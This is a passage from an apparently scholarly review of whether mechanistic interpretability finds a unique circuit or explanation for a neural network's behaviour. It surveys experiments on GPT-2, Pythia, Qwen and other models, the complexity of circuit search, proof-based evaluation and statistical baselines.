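Results from toy networks may not hold for real ones, because toy tasks are so small that a circuit can pass by luck. A pretrained language model has far too many parts for anyone to repeat the exhaustive counts, but researchers can search a small part of it exhaustively, or run the same search many times and compare the results.

### The Lion King neurons

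In an experiment in Cammarata's essay on neurons, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons connected with the film changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. When 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The group affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect requires removing all 18 neurons or whether removing a different group could have the same effect.

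In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the engineer Ömer Tekin Yavuz studied both questions in three smaller models, each with its own groups of neurons. The test questions had two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

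A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions where the full group changed the answer.

| Model | Smallest subset that changed the Lion King answer | Smallest subset, range across questions | Questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 neurons | 1–6 | 3 of 10 |
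| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 neurons | 1–8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 neurons | 1–7 | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would write. The only case with such a check was the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, where four subsets each made the model write "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this is an exploratory finding.

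Simple addition may explain why the sets of neurons that work are sometimes separate and sometimes overlap. Suppose each of four neurons can reduce the right answer's lead by 2. If the lead is 3, any two neurons can overturn it, so the four can be split into two separate pairs that each work. If the lead is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three share at least two. Only the lead differs between these cases. Real neurons behaved roughly this way, with a scaled sum of their individual effects typically accounting for 84–90% of the variation between subsets.

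Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but did not seem to carry any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, which were nearly identical, changed almost nothing. The model seems to depend on a constant signal from these neurons. Someone who had tested only one question, with random neurons as the control, might have concluded that the selected neurons represented its answer, such as Paris.

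The groups for the two-step questions were more specific, with much weaker effects on other questions. But copying in activations from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead considerably, so part of the effect is probably general disruption.

These subsets are enough to change an answer, but they may not be enough to produce one. Researchers have to search the whole model to find out whether it has several circuits that can each do a task.

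### Why a search can return several circuits

Circuits can have little in common for several reasons, and low overlap alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may be redundant, with several parts that can each do the job. The search method may be unstable, so that small changes in the data or settings alter which parts it keeps. Or the ambiguity may be real, because incompatible accounts of what the model computes, or where it computes it, fit all the evidence equally well.

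In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that overlap little with each other, mainly in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the naming task. A circuit in a language model usually consists of attention heads and MLP layers, joined by connections called edges. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges. The search method trains an on-off switch for each edge, keeping as few edges as possible while the model still gives the right answers with all the others set to zero. In later runs, they added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

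The first two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Pairs of circuits for eight other tests, involving grammar and computer code, shared 5% to 11% of their edges and were at least 91% accurate. But the two naming circuits shared 64% of their attention heads and MLP layers, so they differed mostly in the connections between these components.

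The circuits from 20 runs on the naming task used 7,382 distinct edges in total, and only 11 of those edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. Yet those 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate, so circuits that share very few edges can still have much of their function in common.

They then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. With only these three edges, the model was 86.7% accurate. Deleting any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Deleting one edge already breaks the path, so the model can work without it. The drop in accuracy after a second deletion must come from breaking other paths that use the same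 edges.

Whether the three edges are essential also depends on the definition of the task. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But when the researchers divided the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits without these edges for each group.

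### Does the model use all these circuits?

Earlier research found backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until someone removes the heads that normally perform the task. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because they are all active during normal operation. Their tests only weakly support this, since they ran each circuit with everything else set to zero.

One of their own results also complicates the claim. Removing the first naming circuit from the model removes only 96 of the second circuit's edges, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the roughly 30,000 edges outside the circuits interfere. Similarly, deleting one copy of h₂ from the doubled XOR network left a complete working pair, but the network still failed. The experiments therefore show that GPT-2 Small contains many subsets of edges that can do the task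 in isolation, but not that it normally runs several complete circuits side by side.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. The number of possible subsets of a model's parts grows very quickly with the model's size. If the effects of the parts roughly add up, some subsets with little in common must have almost the same total effect. Those subsets will give the same answers as long as the top two candidate answers are never nearly tied.

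The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because the theorem's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the circuits stay close to the full model, since two subsets can have the same effect and both be wrong. The second is that the circuits have to match few outputs. The proof treats each attention head and MLP layer as one removable part, which gives GPT-2 Small 12 × 13 = 156 parts and at most 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. Each extra number that the circuits have to match at least doubles the number of possible effects the proof must allow for. By the time they have to match 156 numbers, such as the scores of two names on 78 prompts, the guarantee no longer holds.

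Some of the variety among circuits comes from requiring them to reproduce only a small part of what the model does. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% under the first requirement and by 34% under the second.

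### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether differences between circuits correspond to differences in what the model computes. In its main task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The task stayed the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a standard search method that goes through the edges and removes each one that makes little difference to the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

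In the largest model, circuits for rarer and more common words overlapped by only 37% on average. But circuits for the same condition, found using fresh samples of words, overlapped by only 39%, so the difference between conditions is little evidence that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found in only one condition were useful only there. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and measured how much accuracy rose in each condition. The rise in the other conditions was 81–97% as large as in the condition the edges came from. They also copied activations between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, just as it did when both runs used words from the same band. The researchers call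 this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but the computation doesn't seem to be.

A test like this is convincing only if it can detect real specialisation. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. Separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The same search and transfer tests distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect specialisation, although mechanisms may be less clearly separated in naturally trained models.

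The study's figures on how often circuits agree are much weaker evidence of a shared computation than the transfer tests and the copied activations. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was 88–96%, so they would agree about 79–92% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

The study shows that the method is unstable and that different subsets of edges can be interchangeable. Its results are also consistent with the model containing several independent pathways, but the researchers say that showing this would require targeted removal of several circuits. A similar experiment on subject–verb agreement also found different circuits and broad transfer.

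The way researchers score a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### How much comes from the method?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured instability directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They applied a popular method, EAP-IG, to three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes, which is much faster than intervening on every edge.

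Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, an edge's importance differed considerably from one input to the next even when the effects were calculated exactly, by intervening on one edge at a time. The standard deviation was often about half the average. With a simpler version of the fast method, it often exceeded the average.

These differences affect which edges the circuit includes. The researchers resampled each dataset 100 times, leaving out some examples and repeating others, and reran the whole search each time. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The overlap was about 80% when they generated fresh examples or paraphrased the prompts.

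Changing the settings could matter even more. In one task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two defensible versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of examples, respectively. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three edges.

But some of the circuits in this comparison were poor. On the naming task, they disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of examples. Differences between circuits that fail this often are weak evidence that the model has several valid ones.

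The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on choices unrelated to the model's computation. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC examined the attention heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof of non-identifiability. Circuits can change because there are too few examples or the estimates are rough, and more data or better estimates might solve these problems.

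### Do different circuits lead to different explanations?

If several circuits led to the same explanation, it might not matter which one a researcher found. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale tested this by automatically turning circuits into short statements like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act. In the main version, each statement specified whether the behaviour came mostly from early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few parts or many.

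Mahale varied seven choices in a search for naming circuits in GPT-2 Small:

- the objective that the search used to rank edges
- the way of ablating edges
- the kind of altered prompt that supplied replacement values
- the measure of a circuit's success
- the cutoff that determined a circuit's size
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts

All the options came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cutoff. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and 73.2% of pairs had different statements. The most common statement, which 41% of the circuits had, was that the behaviour was spread across many parts, mostly in early layers. The next, which 28% had, was that it involved few parts, mostly in late layers.

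Much of this disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits matched in the same way, 38% of pairs disagreed. The search results therefore reflected something about the model, but not enough to determine where the behaviour was located.

Phantom specialisation offers the possible defence that the circuits might all perform the same computation despite their different edges. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right therefore gave almost no information about which ones another got right.

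This is strong evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model has many valid ones. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%, and about a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. A circuit with 51% accuracy is close to guessing, and two such circuits would agree only by chance. The low kappa among the larger circuits is more informative, because those circuits mostly gave the right answer but made their mistakes on different prompts. All the circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size.

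Mahale's results don't contradict those of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which kept the method and settings fixed for each model and changed only the words. In its four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method itself, included many circuits that performed poorly, and studied only one model and one task.

### Can one explanation include the redundancy?

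Someone could accept all these findings and still think that each model has one correct explanation. An aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines still has one complete explanation of how it flies, which includes both engines and the fact that either is enough. Similarly, a single description covers all seven circuits in the doubled XOR network, namely the OR/AND formula with a spare copy of each neuron.

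In Yavuz's experiments, such a description can be much shorter than a list of every subset that changes an answer. It consists of the effect of each of the 12 neurons, the size of the right answer's lead, and a scaling factor. These numbers roughly predict the results for all 4,096 subsets, so two researchers who had found different subsets would have no reason to argue after seeing the numbers.

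For the naming task in GPT-2 Small, a complete description would be much longer. The 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found use almost a quarter of the model's edges. The description would also have to explain why removing one circuit disables the model even though most of another remains. It might be correct, but it would lose much of the simplicity that makes circuits useful as explanations.

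A complete description can include redundancy, and better methods can reduce instability, but neither would resolve the disagreement between Alice and Bob, who already agreed about every neuron. The experiments on language models don't test for this kind of ambiguity, because they compare sets of neurons or edges rather than rival algorithms. The statements about early and late layers come closest, but they contradict each other only if each circuit has to include everything that matters. A clearer case of ambiguity would be two different algorithms for the same behaviour in one language model that both correctly predicted the effects of the same interventions.

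## Which further requirements could single out one explanation?

Méloux and colleagues suggested stricter criteria as one response to the many explanations they found. Researchers have since proposed several. Some add tests that an explanation must pass, while others change what researchers report or the question they try to answer.

### Accounting for every component

Wang and colleagues, who first traced the naming circuit in GPT-2 Small, required a circuit to be complete as well as faithful. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two performing similarly. In symbols, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| must be small for every subset K of C, where F measures performance, M is the model and C is the circuit.

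*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, gives a small example of the redundancy that this requirement detects. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. If a researcher sets every node outside a circuit to zero, three circuits are faithful: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. If A is then removed from both the circuit {A} and the full network, the circuit always outputs 0, while the network still copies its input through B. So {A} is incomplete, and by symmetry so is {B}, which leaves only {A, B}.

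An intervention gives the same result. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit {B}, which doesn't contain A, still predicts 0. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, because each explanation still has to pass all the earlier tests. It is obvious which nodes to change in this network, but a large one may have backup paths that work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

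An exact test of completeness also requires a lot of computation. A circuit with 30 components has 2³⁰ subsets, more than a billion, so Wang and colleagues proposed testing only a sample of them.

More than one circuit can pass even an exact test. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a network in which one node, A, does the whole task. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the output node adds all three. Deleting one of the constants makes the answer wrong, but deleting both changes nothing. By Wang and colleagues' definitions, {A} and {A, +1, −1} are both faithful, complete and minimal. The larger circuit counts as minimal because the definition considers components one at a time, and each constant matters while the other is present.

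A stricter definition could require that no group of components be removable, which would leave only {A}. But which circuits count as minimal also depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. If the two constants count as a single node, the larger circuit is not minimal even under the original definition. The full network is complete however anyone divides it, so completeness is useful only alongside a preference for smaller explanations.

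### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) develops criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Simplicity rules out explanations with unnecessary parts, such as the circuit with the two constants. But explanations can still tie, as they did in the doubled XOR network. Swapping A and B in the network that computes A OR B leaves it unchanged, so any rule that ignores their names must rank {A} and {B} equally.

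When explanations differ in length, which one is shorter can depend on the language they are written in. With the gates AND, OR and NOT, the XOR formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) uses four gates, and the equivalent formula (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b) uses five. If the only gates are OR and a combined "AND NOT", the second formula needs three gates and the first needs four, because a AND b has to become a AND NOT (a AND NOT b). If XOR is itself a gate, the shortest description is that one gate, which doesn't show how the network works.

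The choice of language matters less for long descriptions. One general-purpose programming language can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, so the shortest programs for a task differ in length by at most the length of the translator. But the explanations people want are short, and a difference of only one or two gates reversed the ranking here.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

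Suppose researchers agreed on a language and always wanted the smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard that circuit would be to find in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like those in the XOR examples. They called a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when the rest of the network is set to zero.

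Their results use standard classes of computational difficulty. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. The class #P covers the corresponding problems of counting solutions.

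| Question about a network | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
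| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't lose | Polynomial time | Open |

The problem in the first row is harder when the circuit must work on all inputs, because even checking a solution is then difficult. A researcher can test a circuit on one input by running it once, but n binary inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and the circuit might fail on any of them. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and computer scientists believe that problems in this class can be harder than anything in NP. A circuit that passes on a researcher's test set may therefore fail on other inputs, and there may be no quick way to find out. The second row is directly relevant to uniqueness because it concerns how many rivals a circuit has.

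The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage a researcher chooses. They also ruled out three weaker approximation guarantees, for algorithms that may occasionally fail or run slowly.

The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. In the doubled XOR network on the input (0, 1), someone might delete one copy of h₁ without effect, then delete the other, see the output change, and restore it. This leaves one copy of h₁ and both copies of h₂. The circuit is quasi-minimal because removing the remaining h₁ would change the output, even though neither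 copy of h₂ is needed for this input. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, the standard edge-removal method, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones, which would help explain why its results vary so much.

Related problems are also hard. A degenerate circuit is a set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest one is hard for PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP, and that some approximate versions are too. But that result concerns abstract models of biological circuits, and Adolfi and colleagues don't think it carries over to artificial networks. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exactly minimising the whole network, instead of finding the smallest circuit in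 a given one, is NP-hard even when the input is a single number.

All these theorems are about the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far points the other way. For problems in NP, researchers could also use solvers that often work well in practice. Hardness implies that researchers will often be unable to tell whether they have found a smallest circuit, but it doesn't imply that there are several.

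### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by the performance guarantee it yields. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation should yield a high minimum with a short calculation, because someone who understands the network can skip many cases.

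They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks seemed to do this by attending more to larger numbers, with the attention rising about 3.4 times for each step up, and then copying what they attended to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of this account. Three of them illustrate the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
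|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | About 2²⁵ |
| Also replace groups of similar cases with the worst case | 70.2% | About 2²¹ |

The first proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The second relies on attention taking a weighted average, so if the network is right for certain extreme mixtures of numbers, it is also right for the mixtures in between. The third uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

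Guarantees were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length. The method can therefore partly check whether an explanation is true of a particular network. The program cannot use a vague explanation, and a false one generally leads to a poor guarantee.

The method doesn't single out one explanation, because nobody has a rule for weighing a proof's length against the strength of its guarantee. The second proof's guarantee is about 25 percentage points higher than the third's, but the proof takes about 16 times as many operations. A proof must also allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A correct explanation could therefore score badly,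 especially in a deep network, where small errors can accumulate over many layers.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Proofs have helped settle one disagreement about networks that learn to combine permutations. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S₅. Carrying out two of these rearrangements in a row gives another of the 120, called their product. The networks have one hidden layer and are trained to output the product of two permutations, x and y, much as the modular addition networks were trained to output a sum.

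Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks use representations, which replace each permutation with a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The network would multiply the matrices for x and y, then select the answer whose matrix matches the product. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights came from a single irreducible representation, one that doesn't split into smaller ones.

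Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture and argued in 2024 for a different algorithm, based on cosets. A typical coset here is the set of 24 permutations that send one particular object to one position. A neuron receives one value from x and one from y, and these cancel when the product is in the neuron's coset. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the coset.

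In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The first account treated the matrix multiplication as a black box. The second did not constrain the weights enough, since many choices of weights would cancel in the right places but only some of them would give a working network.

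Wu and colleagues looked more closely at the weights and found small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For S₅, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. A full circuit has neurons for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Measuring the vectors along a fixed direction in the circuit gives each object a number, t₁ to t₅.

For a candidate answer z, let π be the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every object in place exactly when z is right. If the vectors have length 1, the circuit's formula simplifies to:

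score of z = constant − (5/4) × the sum over all objects i of max(0, t_π(i) − t_i)

The sum is 0 for the right answer. Suppose that, for some wrong answer, π exchanges objects 1 and 2, with t₁ = 3 and t₂ = 1. The sum is then 2, and the score is 2.5 lower. If the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer scores lower than the right one, because rearranging the numbers always gives at least one object a larger number.

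This account covers both earlier observations, because a neuron's input weights have the new form exactly when they come from one irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. It also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s four-dimensional representations much more often than another. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the first and ten for the second, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

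Interventions had not settled which explanation was correct. Stander and colleagues' results fit the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network where that account could not hold. Proofs about the networks' accuracy did distinguish the explanations. For all 100 networks trained on S₅, the proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either. The proof based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as trying every pair of permutations.

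For roughly half the networks, however, the new proof also gave a guarantee of 0%. Many of these networks did not match the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing, so the failures exposed real gaps in the researchers' understanding. A guarantee of 0% is still weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who translates the explanation into a proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their version of the coset proof.

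The dispute could be resolved because each side had part of the mechanism and a fuller description could include both parts. By contrast, Alice's and Bob's formulas both guarantee 100% accuracy on the XOR network, and neither offers an obvious shortcut for checking the network's four inputs, so a proof gives no reason to prefer one.

### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has false positives similar to those in the 2009 experiment that inspired its title, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of uncertainty. In that experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

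The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B random networks are tested and r of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1). Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

This test can reverse the conclusion. In the language model BERT, probes using the activations of any layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than in the randomised copies. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available in the input tokens and survives random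 processing.

Some findings pass a comparison with randomised layers. Probes on Pythia-160M could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after the last randomised layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had made location easier to predict.

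The same test would reject the non-linear alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly, because the trained model could not score any higher. It may be less effective against parasite features, which exploit directions that training created. It also can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing the test is a low bar.

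More broadly, the paper proposes defining each interpretability task by which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. If several allowed explanations tie for the smallest expected error, the task isn't identifiable, and researchers should report all of them. For the network that computes A OR B, someone who tested only its ordinary outputs would report that either path is enough and that the data don't show which one matters.

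Many of these practices take little compute, because they reuse stored activations and don't require retraining the original model. But researchers can still choose the three elements so that a favoured explanation comes out best. The proposal only requires them to declare the choice, so that readers can see, for instance, that the explanation was compared with just one alternative.

### Stating the assumptions

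Lin and Liu would require researchers to say whether a claim is causal and, if it is, to name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. The proposal follows econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so critics know which ones to challenge.

One such assumption in activation patching, a family of methods that copy values between runs, is that the copied values don't activate a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. For sparse autoencoders, researchers assume that the dictionary recovers the model's own features instead of one of many equally good sets, but the experiments with different random seeds call this into question. If the original papers had listed these assumptions, readers would have known sooner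 what to test.

Besides the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined in detail, two people independently coded 30 papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions in any of them. This is weak evidence, because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and could not have seen a section in the main text. They agreed on whether the authors had disclosed any assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu take this low agreement as a sign that disclosure is unclear, but the coding rules may be partly responsible.

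Joshi and colleagues add a way to match the wording of a claim to its evidence. Using a probe to predict a model's refusals from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, and neither does changing how often the model refuses by intervening on that layer. A claim about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt needs even stronger evidence.

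Disclosure requires little more than time and space. It doesn't eliminate any explanation by itself, but it changes "the circuit for this behaviour" to "the smallest circuit our method found, assuming that no backup path exists", which other researchers can try to refute.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) replace the original question with the easier one of whether two networks share an interpretation, without asking what it is. If a small model works the same way as a large one, for example, researchers could study the small one instead.

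They define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, so that both explain the same networks. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure how far each implementation of either interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest distance. For example, if one interpretation's implementations were points at 1 and 2 on a line and the other's were at 2 and 5, the distance would be 3, because the point at 5 is 3 away from the nearest point in the other set, which is at 2.

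Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm samples them. It takes a model whose circuit for a task is known and alters components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether the model's activations, allowing for linear transformations, are more similar to the altered copy's or to the second model's. Finally, it swaps the models' roles and repeats the comparison.

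Each altered copy should be the closer match about half the time if the two models share an interpretation, and nearly always if they don't. The congruity score is 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the average number of times per round, out of two, that the altered copy is closer. Equivalent models have s near 1 and a score near 1, while clearly different models have s near 2 and a score near 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, built them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected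 how closely the methods were related.

For the indirect object naming task, earlier researchers had reported one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Across models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

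They also compared different tasks within GPT-2. The model's prediction of ordinary next tokens had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for naming parts of speech. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar.

The method needs a starting circuit, so it is subject to the same instability as circuit searches. The definition also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that with no restriction, almost any network would implement almost any interpretation, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Sun and Toneva's own theorems relate the distance between interpretations to the similarity of activations, but the upper bound is informative only if the implementations of each interpretation are fairly similar to one another.

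Showing that two networks share an interpretation also doesn't identify that interpretation. The two XOR formulas are not equivalent by this definition, because the network with output h₁ − 2h₂ implements only the OR/AND formula. But the three-neuron network implements both formulas. Two identical copies of it would be perfectly congruent, and Alice and Bob could still give different accounts of how both copies work.

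## Does it matter if several explanations are valid?

Alice and Bob can both predict what their XOR network will do, so it isn't obvious what either would gain by proving the other wrong. Whether their disagreement matters depends on what people want from a mechanistic explanation, and both philosophers and interpretability researchers are divided about that.

### Explanations as tools

Pragmatists, as Méloux and colleagues describe them, ask only that an explanation help someone predict, control or make decisions. The paper cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for this position. In his own theory, an explanation answers a "why" question, and the context determines which alternatives the answer has to rule out. Answering "Why did the model answer 'Simba' rather than 'Scar'?" requires an account of the second step of the *Lion King* riddle. If the question is instead why the model answered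 "Simba" rather than refusing, it needs a quite different explanation, which doesn't compete with the first.

This view is useful because it can show when people are arguing about different things. Méloux and colleagues apply it to the dispute over interpretability illusions, where one side wanted to know how the model normally works and the other pointed out that its own explanations still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think stating these goals resolves the dispute. That seems a little too strong, because the two sides also disagreed about whether the search had found anything in the MLP layer.

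Pragmatism also has a triviality problem. Philosophers objected that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything explain almost anything if nothing limits which facts count as relevant. Unrestricted alignment maps raise the same problem because, at least in principle, they let someone control a network through any algorithm that solves its task. A pragmatist therefore has to say which uses count, and could reasonably require an explanation to be useful on inputs that weren't used to build it.

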